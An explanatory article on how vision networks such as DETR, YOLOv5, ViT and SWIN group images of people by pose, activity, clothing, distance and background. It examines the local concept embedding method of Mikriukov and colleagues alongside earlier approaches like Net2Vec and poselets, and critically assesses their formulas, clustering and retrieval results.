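# How vision networks group images of people by pose, activity, clothing and setting

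## What it means for a network to represent people and to divide them into groups

A vision network is a computer model that converts the pixels of a picture into lists of numbers, then uses those lists to produce an answer, such as the name of an object or a box around it. The lists are the network's representation of the picture. Two pictures of people can have very different lists, and across thousands of pictures the lists often form groups that a human can name, such as surfers, skiers, tennis players, or small figures in the distance. Researchers look for these groups to find out what a network has learned about people beyond the label "person", and where it might make mistakes.

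Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023), in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, computed a list of numbers for a person photographed with a surfboard and ranked other photographs by how close their lists were to it. The nearest ones showed surfing and other water activities, although the label on the query was just "person". A crouching body, a wetsuit, a board or a lot of blue water could each produce the same neighbours, so the search alone doesn't show which of these mattered or whether the network has a notion of a surfer.

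### Layers, vectors and distance

A network consists of layers, each of which computes new numbers from the numbers in the layer before. In a convolutional network, each layer consists of channels, and each channel has its own filter, a small set of weights that slides across the whole input. This produces a grid of numbers called the channel's activation map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs and low values elsewhere. A layer with C channels therefore produces a C × H × W block of numbers, where H and W are the height and width of the grid. The C values at any one position in the grid, one from each channel, form a vector (an ordered list of numbers) that describes one spot in the picture.

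A vision transformer cuts the picture into square patches and carries one vector per patch through its layers. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, a picture of 224 by 224 pixels gives a grid of 14 by 14 patches. Arranging the vectors by patch position gives one grid for each entry of the vector, and each of these grids can be treated as an activation map. Mikriukov and colleagues do this to compare transformers with convolutional networks. One of their six networks, an object detector called DETR, combines the two designs. Its convolutional part produces 2,048 channels, and a further step compresses them to 256 before the transformer layers.

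A vector with 256 entries is a point in a space with 256 axes, and two points in that space have a distance:

d(u, w) = √[(u₁ − w₁)² + (u₂ − w₂)² + … + (u_C − w_C)²]

Suppose a layer had only three channels, and three photographs gave the vectors (3, 0, 1), (3, 1, 1) and (0, 4, 1). The distance between the first two vectors is 1, and the distance between the first and the last is 5. The surfboard search finds "nearest neighbours" by measuring distance in the same way, but with many more channels.

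A direction in the space assigns a weight to each channel. Multiplying each channel's activation by its weight and adding the products gives a score that rises as a point moves along the direction. If the score is high on the pixels of a person and low everywhere else, the list of weights is a concept vector for "person". Researchers use weighted sums because a concept usually spreads over several channels, and a single channel commonly responds to several unrelated things. Adding concept vectors together also makes some sense. Mikriukov and colleagues cite earlier work by Fong and Vedaldi in which the vector for "tree" was close to the sum of those for "wood" and "green".

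Each point in the surfboard search was a local concept embedding, a weight list of this kind fitted to a single photograph, rather than a set of raw activations. A weight list fitted to separate a person from one particular background depends partly on that background.

A cluster is a set of points that an algorithm finds to be close together, and it may not match a subcategory, which is a kind of picture that a human can describe, such as "person surfing". Many clustering algorithms will return five groups if someone asks for five, even when the points are spread evenly with no gaps. This probably happens with apparent size. People in photographs stand at every distance from the camera, so "near" and "far" groups may be two ends of a continuous range that the algorithm has split.

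### Cues on the person and cues around the person

Pose, clothing and apparent size are person-bound cues, meaning they lie within the person's outline. Surrounding cues lie outside it and include objects such as a surfboard, the waves and the type of scene. Activity doesn't fit neatly into either category because people usually recognise it from both kinds of cue. A raised arm might belong to a tennis player or to someone hailing a taxi, and the racket that identifies the tennis player is outside the outline.

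The literature doesn't always separate the attributes of a person from the setting. Mikriukov and colleagues write that their vectors for people group by distance and by context, and they count pose, activity, outfit and background all as "context". That fairly describes what a viewer notices in the groups, but it leaves open the main question of whether the network has divided people or places.

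It is hard to tell from ordinary photographs whether a network groups people by pose, activity, clothing or setting, because these cues often occur together. A photograph of a surfer often shows someone in a wetsuit crouching on a board in the sea. Few photographs show someone in a surfing pose in a car park, and without such pictures, a network could use any one of these cues and still put the same images together.

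Checking where the activation sits in the grid doesn't help much either, because its position shows where the network stored information, which may have come from elsewhere in the image. In the early layers of a convolutional network, each position draws on only a small area of the image, but that area widens with depth. In DETR and the standard vision transformer, every patch can exchange information with every other patch from the first transformer layer on. A vector at a position on the surfer's chest may therefore contain information about the waves.

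### Readable, clustered, used

Three claims about a cue often pass for one another:

- someone can read the cue from the representation;
- the cue forms clusters;
- the network's output depends on the cue.

Each needs its own test.

To test whether a cue is readable, researchers collect vectors for pictures with known labels, such as "standing" and "sitting", and train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict the label from the vector. If the probe does well on new pictures, the vectors contain information about the cue, but that information may still contribute very little to the distances between them. For example, vectors might have 256 entries, with any two photographs differing by 1 in each of the first 255 for various unrelated reasons. The last entry records clothing. It is the same for two people in wetsuits and differs by 4 between a wetsuit and a business suit. A probe that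 uses only this entry will always be right. But the distance between two wetsuit pictures is √255, or about 16.0, and the distance from a wetsuit picture to a business suit picture is √271, or about 16.5. In real data, noise would hide this 3 per cent difference from a clustering algorithm.

So a readable cue need not form clusters. The reverse inference, from clusters to a readable cue, is safer. If a cluster contains nearly all the surfers and hardly anyone else, cluster membership can be used to identify surfing, or at least something that goes with surfing in that collection, possibly the water.

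A network depends on a cue, such as the setting, if it uses that cue to produce its output. Neither probes nor clusters can establish this. A detector gives a surfer and a skier the same label, so its final layers may discard the information that separated them in earlier layers. If the final layers keep some of that information, the network could detect a person on a beach with more confidence than the same person in an office. Researchers can test for dependence by changing the cue, holding everything else fixed, and checking whether the output changes.

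In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) hid the faces in a standard collection of labelled photographs and trained a range of networks on the altered pictures. Blurring the faces reduced the share of pictures for which the right category was among a network's five best guesses by only 0.4 percentage points on average, and covering them with grey reduced it by 0.7. Because the faces were obscured in both training and testing, the result shows that a network can learn the categories nearly as well without faces. It doesn't show whether a network trained on intact pictures relies on faces, which would have to be tested by showing such a network altered pictures without retraining it.

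### Where "person" comes from in training

How a network came by the category affects what a division inside it could mean.

Mikriukov and colleagues tested versions of detectors such as DETR and YOLOv5 that were trained on MS COCO, a collection of everyday scenes with outlines and boxes for objects in 80 categories, including "person". Training pushes these networks to label everybody "person", whatever they are doing or wearing, and no label separates surfers from skiers. But surfboards, skis and tennis rackets are also COCO categories, so training directly pushes a detector to encode surfboards, which are usually right next to surfers.

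The four classifiers in the same study (MobileNetV3, EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN) were trained on ImageNet-1k, which has 1,000 categories but no general one for people. Yang and colleagues count three categories that name a kind of person: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. But they found 562,626 faces in 243,198 of the collection's 1,431,093 images (17 per cent), using an automatic face detector whose results human workers then corrected. In 106 categories, more than half the images contain a face.

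| Group of ImageNet-1k categories | Images with at least one face |
|---|---|
| Clothing | 58.9% |
| Musical instruments | 47.6% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 35.3% |
| Insects | 1.8% |
| Birds | 1.7% |

These figures probably understate how many images contain people, since a person seen from behind or far away may show no face. They also show that the people in the classifiers' training images were wearing the garment, playing the instrument or riding the vehicle that the label names. Over 90 per cent of the images in ImageNet's "volleyball" and "military uniform" categories have faces. A classifier learns to separate these two sets of pictures of people by the ball and the clothing, and nothing in that task requires it to group them together as pictures of people.

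A group within the category "person" therefore means different things for a COCO detector and an ImageNet classifier. A COCO detector learns the category in training, so a group is a distinction it kept even though it was trained to give all people the same label. For an ImageNet classifier, researchers supply the category when they outline the people in images, and the groups may only reflect the 1,000 labels it was trained on.

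Self-supervised networks train without labels, on a task that the pictures themselves supply, such as matching two differently cropped copies of one photograph or filling in a hidden part. Any grouping of people in them comes from regularities in the pictures and from the choice of task. The grouping can still depend on the background as well as the person, because the sea is as good a clue as the surfer for matching two crops of a beach photograph.

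### Several templates for one class

The idea that one label may need several internal models predates deep learning, and early detectors had the division built in by hand. Dalal and Triggs's detector, which won the 2006 round of the PASCAL object detection challenge, used one template per class. It described each small cell of a picture by how strongly the edges in it ran in each direction. It then slid a grid of weights over these values at many positions and sizes, multiplied each value by its weight, and summed the products. A concept vector uses the same kind of weighted sum, but here people designed the features.

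A single rigid template works poorly for detecting people. In *Detecting People Using Mutually Consistent Poselet Activations*, Bourdev, Maji and colleagues (2010) attribute this to variation in clothing, pose, articulation (how the limbs bend) and occlusion (when something hides part of the body).

In *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part Based Models*, Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues represented each class with a mixture of two models. Each model had a coarse filter for the whole object and finer filters for six parts, which could shift from their usual places with a penalty to the score. The score at any position was the higher of the two models' scores. To start the mixture, they sorted the training boxes by the ratio of width to height, split them into two equal groups and trained a filter on each. The procedure then alternated between assigning examples to the better-fitting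 model and refitting the models, which is a form of clustering. For bicycles, one model came to cover side views and the other frontal views. But in their comparison on the 2006 data, the second model mattered for cars and not for people, although movable parts helped.

Poselets divided people much more finely. In *Poselets*, Bourdev and Malik (2009) defined a poselet as a part whose examples are similar in both joint arrangement and appearance. It can cut across anatomical parts, as in "half of a frontal face and a left shoulder", which is easier to find in a picture than a forearm because a forearm looks like any pair of parallel lines. In the 2010 version, Bourdev and colleagues picked 500 random windows on pictures of people and searched other pictures for patches with a similar arrangement of marked body points. They trained one template on the 250 closest matches to each window, then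 kept the 100 or 200 templates that together covered the training examples best. The system detected people in the PASCAL 2009 data with an average precision of 47.8 per cent, which Bourdev and colleagues believed was the best result at the time.

Adding more templates does not cover all the variety in images of people. In *Mid-Level Representation for Visual Recognition*, Nabi (2015) uses human body pose as an example of a long-tailed distribution of subcategories, in which a few are common and a great many are rare. A rare pose provides few examples for a template and few points for a cluster.

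In these older systems, we can at least tell what the groups are based on. Body points determine which patches belong to a poselet, so the groups are defined by the person's body, even if the patches include some background. Felzenszwalb and colleagues used the surroundings in a separate last step, where a second classifier rescored each detection from its original score, the position of its box and the highest score in the picture from each of the 20 class detectors. Researchers could measure what the surroundings contributed by leaving that step out.

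Learned features then replaced designed ones. *Deep Poselets for Human Detection* (2014) still trained poselet classifiers, but on 256 numbers taken from inside a network that had learned to distinguish 150 poselet types. Later detectors such as YOLOv5 and DETR dropped the explicit templates, so we have to search their internal vectors to find out how they group people.

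## How a concept vector is fitted to each image and clustered

Finding groups of people in a layer starts with finding how the layer represents "person". Older methods look for a single concept vector that represents it across a whole dataset. TCAV (Kim et al., 2018) does this with whole images. A researcher collects images with and without the concept, then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets by their activations in one layer. The classifier's weights are the concept vector. This method doesn't require anyone to outline the people in the images, but the training also doesn't tie the vector to the pixels that show a person. If most of the images of people were taken on beaches, the classifier may be able to separate the two sets just as well by detecting sand.

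Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, used masks instead. A mask has a 1 at every pixel that belongs to the concept and a 0 everywhere else. For each channel, they chose a threshold that only 0.5 per cent of its activations exceed, then set activations above it to 1 and the rest to 0. They then learned one weight per channel so that the weighted sum of the resulting maps matched the concept's masks across all the training images. They used BRODEN, a collection of more than 60,000 images with usable masks for 682 concepts.

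The score for a match was its intersection over union (IoU), the number of pixels in both the predicted and the true mask divided by the number in either. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect fit. Weighted combinations of channels scored higher on average than the best single channel, and up to four times as high for some colours. But adding more channels didn't always help. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, scores peaked at 16 channels for objects, 8 for materials and parts, and 128 for colours.

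A vector for "person" fitted in this way has to separate every person in the dataset from every background. Channels that help with many pictures get large weights. A kind of picture that makes up a few per cent of the data contributes a few per cent of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces), so the vector can fit those pictures badly without raising the loss much.

One might try to rescue the rare kinds by drawing random subsets and fitting a vector to each, in the hope that one subset consists of a single kind. Mikriukov and colleagues calculate the odds for 100 pictures of which 10 are of one kind. There are about 1.73 × 10¹³ ways to draw 10 pictures from 100, and only one of them picks exactly those ten:

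P = 1 / C(100, 10) ≈ 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁴

The probability that even seven or more of the ten images are of the rare kind is only about 8 × 10⁻⁷, while 33 per cent of draws contain none and another 41 per cent contain just one. This practically rules out finding an unknown kind by luck. But someone who already suspects that surfers are a kind can pick them out by hand and fit a vector to them.

Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) also describe a concept once for the whole dataset, but they use a region instead of a single direction. They fit these concept activation regions with a kernel classifier, which scores a new point by its similarity to labelled examples and gives nearby examples the most weight. The region can curve or split into separate parts, so near and distant people can both count as "person" without lying in the same direction. Mikriukov and colleagues object that such a region still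 has a sharp edge, whereas the concepts in their networks often overlap, as "car" and "truck" do. The classifier also doesn't identify the region's separate parts, so someone looking for groups would still have to find them.

### Fitting a vector to one photograph

Mikriukov and colleagues keep most of Net2Vec but train on a single image. The result is a local concept embedding (LoCE), the kind of vector used in the surfboard search.

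The mask covers every person in the picture, so a surfer and a bystander on the same beach share one LoCE that mixes the two. Fitting a separate vector to each person would avoid this, but it would require separate outlines and a way to keep the other people from counting as background.

The network processes the photograph, and one chosen layer produces C activation maps, one per channel. For a transformer, the researchers arrange the patch vectors into maps and drop any vector that doesn't belong to a patch, such as the "class" vector that a ViT uses to make its final prediction. In DETR, this works for the encoder, which processes the photograph, but not for the decoder, because its vectors represent candidate objects and have no position in a grid.

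Each map then gets a weight. Adding up the weighted maps and resizing the sum to 100 × 100 gives a score for each cell, and a sigmoid function squeezes that score into the range from 0 to 1:

M(i, j) = σ( v₁a₁(i, j) + v₂a₂(i, j) + … + v_C a_C(i, j) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Here aₖ is the resized map of channel k and vₖ is its weight. Cells with M above 0.5 count as person. The sum uses the activation values directly, whereas Net2Vec first converts them to on or off. Because the sum has no constant term, a sum of zero gives M = 0.5, and a background cell needs a negative sum to fall below the cut-off. In layers whose activations are never negative, this can happen only if channels with negative weights are active in that cell.

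The loss measures how badly M fits the mask:

L = −(1/N) Σ [ α·M·c + (1 − α)(1 − M)(1 − c) ]

N is the number of cells, here 10,000, and c is 1 on a person and 0 elsewhere. α is the share of the picture not covered by people. If people fill 10 per cent of the picture, α is 0.9, so each person cell has weight 0.9 and each background cell 0.1. Both areas then have the same total weight, 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Without this weighting, a mask that marks nobody would count as 90 per cent right.

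The formula that Mikriukov and colleagues print lacks a minus sign at the front, although they look for the vector with the smallest loss. In the 10 per cent example, the printed formula gives 0.18 for a perfect mask and 0 for a perfectly inverted one, so minimising it would select everything except the people. The omission is almost certainly a misprint. Fong and Vedaldi's formula has the minus sign, and Mikriukov and colleagues state that they use the same loss. Their fitted masks also overlap well with the true ones, with a mean IoU between 0.64 and 0.75 across the eight DETR layers they tested on MS COCO, which minimising the printed formula could not have produced.

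The formula in both papers also omits the logarithms used in binary cross-entropy, a standard loss for yes-or-no predictions, although Fong and Vedaldi call it by that name. Because a sigmoid is almost flat at its ends, without the logarithm a cell that the current weights get badly wrong has almost no effect on how they change, and the fit can get stuck in a poor solution. Mikriukov and colleagues acknowledge this, call the loss a "pseudo-BCE" and keep it so that they can compare their results with Net2Vec.

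### Why every fit starts from zero

All the weights start at zero. AdamW, a common optimisation algorithm that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, then updates them for 50 epochs (passes through the training set) with a learning rate of 0.1. Because the training set is one image, each epoch is a single step.

With all weights at zero, M is 0.5 everywhere, and the slope of the loss for channel k simplifies to

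∂L/∂vₖ = −¼ α(1 − α) × (mean of aₖ on the people − mean of aₖ on the background)

AdamW moves each weight against its slope, so the first step raises the weights of channels that are more active on the people than around them and lowers the weights of channels that are more active around them. This step is nearly the same size for every channel with a slope, however slight, so the weight of a channel that barely separates the people from the background at first changes about as much as the weight of one that separates them cleanly. Later steps can correct this, but 50 steps may not correct it completely.

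Mikriukov and colleagues chose to start every weight at 0 because those fits failed least often. They fitted vectors to 950 MS COCO samples, 50 from each of 19 categories, and counted a fit as a failure if its IoU was 0. In one DETR layer, 96.6 per cent of the fits failed when every weight started at 1, against 1.2 per cent from zero. But in SWIN, a transformer whose patches at first exchange information only within small windows, 96.7 per cent of the fits from zero failed in the earliest layer tested. In the third layer tested, 47.6 per cent failed from zero, against 18.3 per cent when the starting weights were drawn at random from a normal distribution. They used only SWIN's later layers for the comparisons that followed.

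Starting every LoCE at zero also affects the distances between LoCEs, which arguably matters more for clustering. If a channel is inactive throughout a photograph, its weight receives no gradient and stays at zero. With a random start, the weight would stay near its random initial value, so the LoCEs of two surfers would differ by chance in a channel for snow that was never active in either picture.

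A single photograph may also leave many of the concept vector's weights undetermined. The standard ViT has 768 channels but only 196 patches, so the vector's weights can change in at least 572 independent directions without altering the map. Many different sets of weights therefore give the same mask, and which one the fitting produces depends on the starting point and the optimiser. Mikriukov and colleagues argue that a linear model is too simple to overfit one image, but that simplicity doesn't make the weights unique.

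The 100 × 100 resolution is a compromise between reliable fits and computation. On a 50 × 50 grid, a photograph 640 pixels wide has cells about 13 pixels across, and a small, distant figure can disappear from the mask. Between 1.7 and 8.4 per cent of fits in the DETR layers failed at 50 × 50. The rate was at most 1.2 per cent at 100 × 100 and zero at 200 × 200, which takes four times as much computation as 100 × 100. Since tiny masks are a main cause of failure, the failed fits probably include a disproportionate number of distant people.

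Clustering treats any change in a LoCE as a difference, so it matters how much a LoCE changes when nothing relevant in the picture does. Mikriukov and colleagues added noise to the pictures, kept the masks the same and correlated the old and new vectors. In DETR's second encoder layer, the correlation was 0.97 with noise at 1 per cent of the pixel range and 0.62 at 10 per cent. Turning 1 per cent of the pixels black or white lowered it to 0.40. They describe LoCEs as robust, and unrelated vectors with this many components would correlate at close to zero. But two centred vectors of equal length with a correlation of 0.62 are about 0.87 of that length apart, so differences in image quality could plausibly affect which pictures are grouped together.

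### Three channels, a surfer and a skier

Suppose a layer has three channels, which respond to limbs, water and snow. In a photograph of a surfer, the cells on the person have activations (1, 0, 0) and the surrounding cells have (0, 1, 0). In a photograph of a skier, the cells on the person again have (1, 0, 0), but the surrounding cells have (0, 0, 1).

For the surfer, the limb channel is more active on the person and the water channel more active off it. The first step from zero changes the weights to (0.1, −0.1, 0). Because the loss gives both areas equal weight, the two non-zero weights keep growing at the same rate, and the LoCE points in the direction (1, −1, 0). The skier's LoCE points in the direction (1, 0, −1). At this scale their distance is

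√[(1 − 1)² + (−1 − 0)² + (0 − (−1))²] = √2

The difference between the two vectors comes entirely from water and snow. The limb weight is the same in both, and so are the activations on the two people. A clustering algorithm would still separate the surfer from the skier, and someone looking at the photographs in each group would see two kinds of athlete.

A LoCE encodes a contrast between the person and the background in one photograph. Mikriukov and colleagues describe this contrast as an advantage. In their example, the vector for a cat on a sofa is roughly "fluffy" minus "sofa", and with a dog beside the cat it might be "fluffy" minus "dog". This helps with finding pictures of cats in similar settings, but it makes it harder to tell whether a network is distinguishing between people or between places, because LoCEs are grouped by how similar their contrasts are.

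Differences between the people can still add to the distance. If a fourth channel responds to crouching, and the surfer crouches while the skier stands upright, the vectors become (1, −1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1, 0). The squared distance rises from 2 to 3, and a third of it is due to pose. Real layers have hundreds of channels, most of which have no clear name, so nobody can simply read off how much each difference contributes to the distance between two real LoCEs.

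The weight of a person-bound cue can also depend on the surroundings. If a surfer in a blue wetsuit is photographed against blue water, a channel for the colour blue is about equally active on and off the person, so its weight stays close to zero. Against pale sand, the channel is more active on the person, so its weight is positive. The two LoCEs then differ in this channel, although the clothing is identical.

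The same cancellation can make a LoCE understate what a layer encodes about the setting. In deep layers, information about a beach may spread over the whole grid, including the cells on the person. A channel that is equally active everywhere doesn't help separate the person from the background, so it gets little weight even if it responds strongly to beaches. The part of the scene that contrasts with the person still shapes the vector.

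Fitting one vector to the same cut-out person on many backgrounds should weaken these effects, but Mikriukov and colleagues leave that to future work.

### Sorting the vectors into groups

The researcher now has one vector per photograph and chooses which ones to cluster. Clustering only the "person" vectors reveals divisions within that category. Adding vectors for other categories, such as cars and dogs, also shows where categories overlap. Mikriukov and colleagues do both, using two clustering methods.

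Ward's method works on the full vectors and builds a tree. Every vector starts as its own cluster, and at each step the algorithm merges the two clusters whose union adds the least spread. For clusters A and B with n_A and n_B members and means m_A and m_B, the added spread is

cost = [n_A n_B / (n_A + n_B)] × ‖m_A − m_B‖²

where ‖m_A − m_B‖ is the distance between the means. Merging continues until everything is in one cluster. Cutting the tree at a chosen height then leaves a set of separate branches, which are the groups. A low cut gives many small groups and a high cut gives a few large ones.

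For a single category, Mikriukov and colleagues choose by hand the height at which to cut the tree. Their automatic rule only works on a mixture of categories. It starts at the top of the tree and accepts a branch as a cluster if more than 80 per cent of its members share a label, or if it holds fewer than 5 per cent of all the vectors. Otherwise it checks the two branches below. If every vector has the label "person", the whole tree passes the first test and the rule returns one cluster. The number of groups among people is therefore partly a human choice, but the clustering algorithm determines the order in which they merge.

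In Ward's method, the increase in squared error from a merge also depends on cluster size, so small clusters are merged more easily. In the toy example, the means of ten identical surfers and ten identical skiers are √2 apart, so merging them increases the error by (100/20) × 2 = 10. With ten surfers and a single skier, the distance is the same but the increase is only (10/11) × 2, or about 1.8. A cut at 5 would keep the two groups of ten apart but put the lone skier in with the surfers. Fitting a vector to each image keeps rare kinds from being lost at the fitting stage, but clustering can still merge them into larger groups.

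Ward's method depends on the vectors' length as well as their direction. The vectors (1, −1, 0) and (2, −2, 0) mark exactly the same cells as person, because doubling every weight never changes whether a sum is above zero. Yet they are √2 apart, as far as the surfer is from the skier. Mikriukov and colleagues mention an alternative that avoids this. It uses cosine distance, which depends only on the angle between two vectors, with complete linkage, which measures the distance between two clusters by their two furthest members.

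Their other method first uses UMAP to reduce each vector to two numbers, so that the collection can be plotted. UMAP finds each vector's nearest neighbours in the full space, then arranges the points so that neighbours stay close together on the plot. It rescales distances around each point according to how far away its neighbours are, which evens out dense and sparse regions. Wide gaps between groups on the plot don't reliably show how far apart the groups were in the full space.

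A Gaussian mixture model then describes the plot as a sum of K oval clouds, each densest at its centre. Every cloud has a position, a shape and a share of the points. More clouds always allow a closer fit, so the researchers need a penalty for adding them, and they use the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

BIC = p ln n − 2 ln L̂

Here n is the number of points, p is the number of adjustable quantities in the model, and L̂ is the likelihood of the data under the best fit. The best model by this measure is the one with the lowest BIC. In two dimensions, each extra cloud adds six adjustable quantities. With 500 points, this adds 6 × ln 500, or about 37, to the BIC, so an extra cloud lowers the BIC only if it raises the log-likelihood by more than 18.6. For the mixture of all categories, Mikriukov and colleagues tried every number of clouds from 1 to 40.

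BIC replaces the hand-picked cut with a fixed rule, but it selects the number of ovals that best describes a plot, which may differ from the number of kinds of picture. Several ovals may fit a long curved band better than one, so BIC can also split a continuous range such as distance from the camera. UMAP can produce clumps that are less distinct in the full space. Agreement between the two methods would be more convincing than either result alone, although both start from the same LoCEs, which mix person and background. Mikriukov and colleagues report that the two methods give similar results overall and leave a systematic comparison for later.

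The network need not have learned from labels, as long as the test pictures have masks. *Local Concept Embeddings in the Context of Self-Supervised Learning* (Paulke, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) applied LoCE to networks trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes, with three self-supervised methods. The most distinct and coherent clusters came from a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore deliberately corrupted pictures.

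### Using a cluster's average as a concept vector

A LoCE fits one photograph and may work badly on any other. The surfer's vector (1, −1, 0) gives snow a score of 0, which is the cut-off. If the snow also slightly activates the limb channel, the score becomes positive and the vector marks the snow as person.

Averaging makes the vectors reusable. For a cluster Q, the cluster mean is

v̄ = (1/|Q|) Σ v, summed over the LoCEs v in Q

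where |Q| is the number of vectors in the cluster. Mikriukov and colleagues call this a sub-global LoCE, and they call the mean of all the LoCEs the global LoCE. Either one can produce a mask for a new picture.

With nine surfers and one skier, the global mean is (1, −0.9, −0.1). Suppose the background in every photograph also activates the limb channel at 0.2. Sea cells then score 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 and correctly count as background, but snow cells score 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 and wrongly count as person, because snow is rare in the set. A separate mean for the skier's cluster, (1, 0, −1), gives snow cells a score of 0.2 − 1 = −0.8, so they count as background.

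Mikriukov and colleagues compared these averages with Net2Vec on 3,212 masks from 19 MS COCO categories, including vehicles and animals as well as people. The mean IoU in two of the layers was:

| Concept vector | DETR, second encoder layer | SWIN, last tested layer |
|---|---|---|
| LoCE, on its own image | 0.68 | 0.55 |
| Best-matching cluster mean | 0.61 | 0.44 |
| Net2Vec, one vector per concept | 0.56 | 0.54 |
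| Global mean of the LoCEs | 0.45 | 0.20 |

Cluster means beat Net2Vec in 13 of the 17 layers compared. The exceptions were the last tested layers of DETR and SWIN and the two later layers of ViT. The advantage may partly come from selection, because the comparison uses the best-matching cluster mean, probably chosen from several for each concept, but only one Net2Vec vector.

The global mean scored below Net2Vec in all 17 layers. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest using the size of this gap to judge how compactly a network stores a concept, since the gap should be small when the concept's LoCEs lie close together. But varied backgrounds also spread LoCEs out. The vectors for the surfer and the skier were √2 apart even though their activations on the person were identical. A large gap for "person" could therefore mean that the network represents people in several distinct ways, or only that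 people appear in many different settings.

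## What the clusters of person images showed in six networks

Mikriukov and colleagues took their 3,212 masks from 2,382 photographs in the MS COCO validation set. Of the masks, 500 are of people, 1,622 are of vehicles in eight categories and 1,090 are of animals in ten categories. To look for groups within "person", they used one layer from each of the six networks and cut the Ward tree at a height they chose by hand.

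The person vectors grouped by pose, activity, outfit, background and distance from the camera. Smaller clusters contained people playing tennis, playing baseball, skiing and surfing.

They don't give the number of person clusters, their sizes or the networks in which each one appeared, and they print pictures of the car clusters but not the person clusters. They had suggested "crowd" and "single person" as a possible division, but they don't mention finding it. They also didn't compare the clusters with labels for pose or clothing, so the cluster names only describe what a viewer thought the photographs had in common.

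### Near, far and four sports

The evidence on distance is better for cars. The car vectors formed near, middle-distance and distant groups in the two detectors, DETR and YOLOv5, but only near and middle-distance groups in the four classifiers. Mikriukov and colleagues suggest that the classifiers lacked a distant group because ImageNet mostly shows objects close up, and because the coarse grids in classifiers' deeper layers lose the details of a distant car. They say the results for other categories, including people, were similar.

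Three distance groups could appear even if distance varied smoothly. Suppose people's apparent sizes are spread evenly over a range, and a clustering algorithm cuts the range into three equal stretches. The variance within each stretch is (1/3)², or one ninth, of the variance of the whole range, so the three groups account for 89 per cent of the variation in size even though there are no gaps between them. If near and distant people really formed separate groups, there should be fewer vectors between the groups than within them. Mikriukov and colleagues don't report whether there are.

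A LoCE's contrast with the surroundings might be enough to produce the sports clusters, since all four sports involve equipment that COCO labels and each has its own surface, such as a court or a snow slope. Mikriukov and colleagues don't mention clusters for sitting, eating or talking, which happen almost anywhere. But they give the sports only as examples, so the omission is weak evidence that no such clusters exist.

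### Which pictures were nearest neighbours

One search result suggests that the distances between images don't depend only on setting. When Mikriukov and colleagues used a photograph of people playing baseball as a query in DETR, the nearest neighbours included people doing other sports, such as skiing, with no stadium around them. They treat this as a difference between how the network and humans represent a concept in context. If only the setting mattered, a ski slope should be a poor match for a baseball field. The match could be explained by an active pose, sports clothing, or a full-length figure against a wide, plain surface, since grass and snow are both fairly uniform. One query can't distinguish between these explanations.

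In other searches, the surroundings did affect which pictures came back. Searching with a picture of a cat next to a monitor or laptop returned other cats next to screens. Mikriukov and colleagues also searched with pictures of capybaras, which were not among the categories the networks had learned. In DETR, a picture of a capybara with a person in the background returned other pictures of capybaras with people.

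Mikriukov and colleagues note that the person clusters agree with the search results. Both use the same distances between vectors, so they would probably agree even if those distances depended only on the images' backgrounds.

They also measured retrieval over the whole collection, using each of the 3,212 vectors as a query and checking whether its nearest neighbours had the same label. Their measure, mean average precision (mAP), runs from 0 to 1 and rewards correct matches near the top of the list. For people, the scores over the five nearest neighbours (mAP@5) were:

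| Network | Middle layer | Deep layer | Last tested layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.76 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| DETR | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.57 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| EfficientNet | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| ViT | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| SWIN | not tested | 0.80 | 0.76 |

Any other person, including someone at a desk, counts as a correct match for a surfer. The scores therefore measure how well the networks separate people from vehicles and animals, not whether they place surfers close to other surfers.

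People also score higher by chance, because they make up 15.6 per cent of the vectors, while an average animal category makes up about 3.4 per cent. The exact chance score depends on the formula's divisor, "the number of relevant items", which is ambiguous. If it meant all 499 other people, no score over five neighbours could exceed about 0.01. If it means the number of people found among the five, random ordering would give about 0.29 for people and 0.07 for an average animal category. If it is always five, the chance score for people is about 0.08. DETR's 0.92 is far above any of these values, but the 0.35 in ViT's middle layer may be only slightly above chance.

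In DETR, the score for people falls from 0.92 in the "deep" layer, which is the second encoder block, to 0.57 in the last tested layer, which is the sixth. Mikriukov and colleagues think that the earlier blocks do most of the general encoding and the later ones concentrate on specific detections, although they call this only an initial indication. The sixth block still contains the information about where people are, because a single Net2Vec vector finds them about equally well in both blocks, with an IoU of 0.63 in the second and 0.64 in the sixth. However, the person LoCEs are less tightly grouped relative to the other LoCEs in the sixth block than in the second.

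### Horses, hands and other odd cases

In EfficientNet, MobileNetV3 and DETR, people were poorly separated from horses. Mikriukov and colleagues attribute this to how often the two appear together. Their measure of separation for two categories A and B is

separation(A, B) = smallest distance between a vector in A and a vector in B / largest distance between any two vectors in A and B combined

The numerator depends on a single pair of vectors. One photograph of a rider in which the two masks nearly coincide could bring it close to zero, even if every other person were far from every horse. Labelling errors can have the same effect, and Mikriukov and colleagues found identical image regions with two different labels among the cars and trucks. The result shows that at least one person vector was close to a horse vector, but not that the two groups were generally mixed. In DETR's second block,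 the retrieval score of 0.92 suggests that mixing was uncommon.

Another version of the measure divides the distance between the closest person and non-person vectors by the average distance between two person vectors. It ranges from 0.20 in SWIN to 0.39 in DETR. In DETR, two person vectors are on average about 2.6 times as far apart as the closest person and non-person vectors. The measure compares a minimum with an average, and every category in the study scores below 1, so a low score alone doesn't show that people are poorly separated. A third measure counts how often a vector's nearest neighbour belongs to another category, and on that measure Mikriukov and colleagues describe people as "highly distinct".

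The outliers were the images whose vectors had the largest total distance to all the others with the same label. One showed only a person's hand. Across the categories, outliers also included images with broken masks, blur or complicated surroundings.

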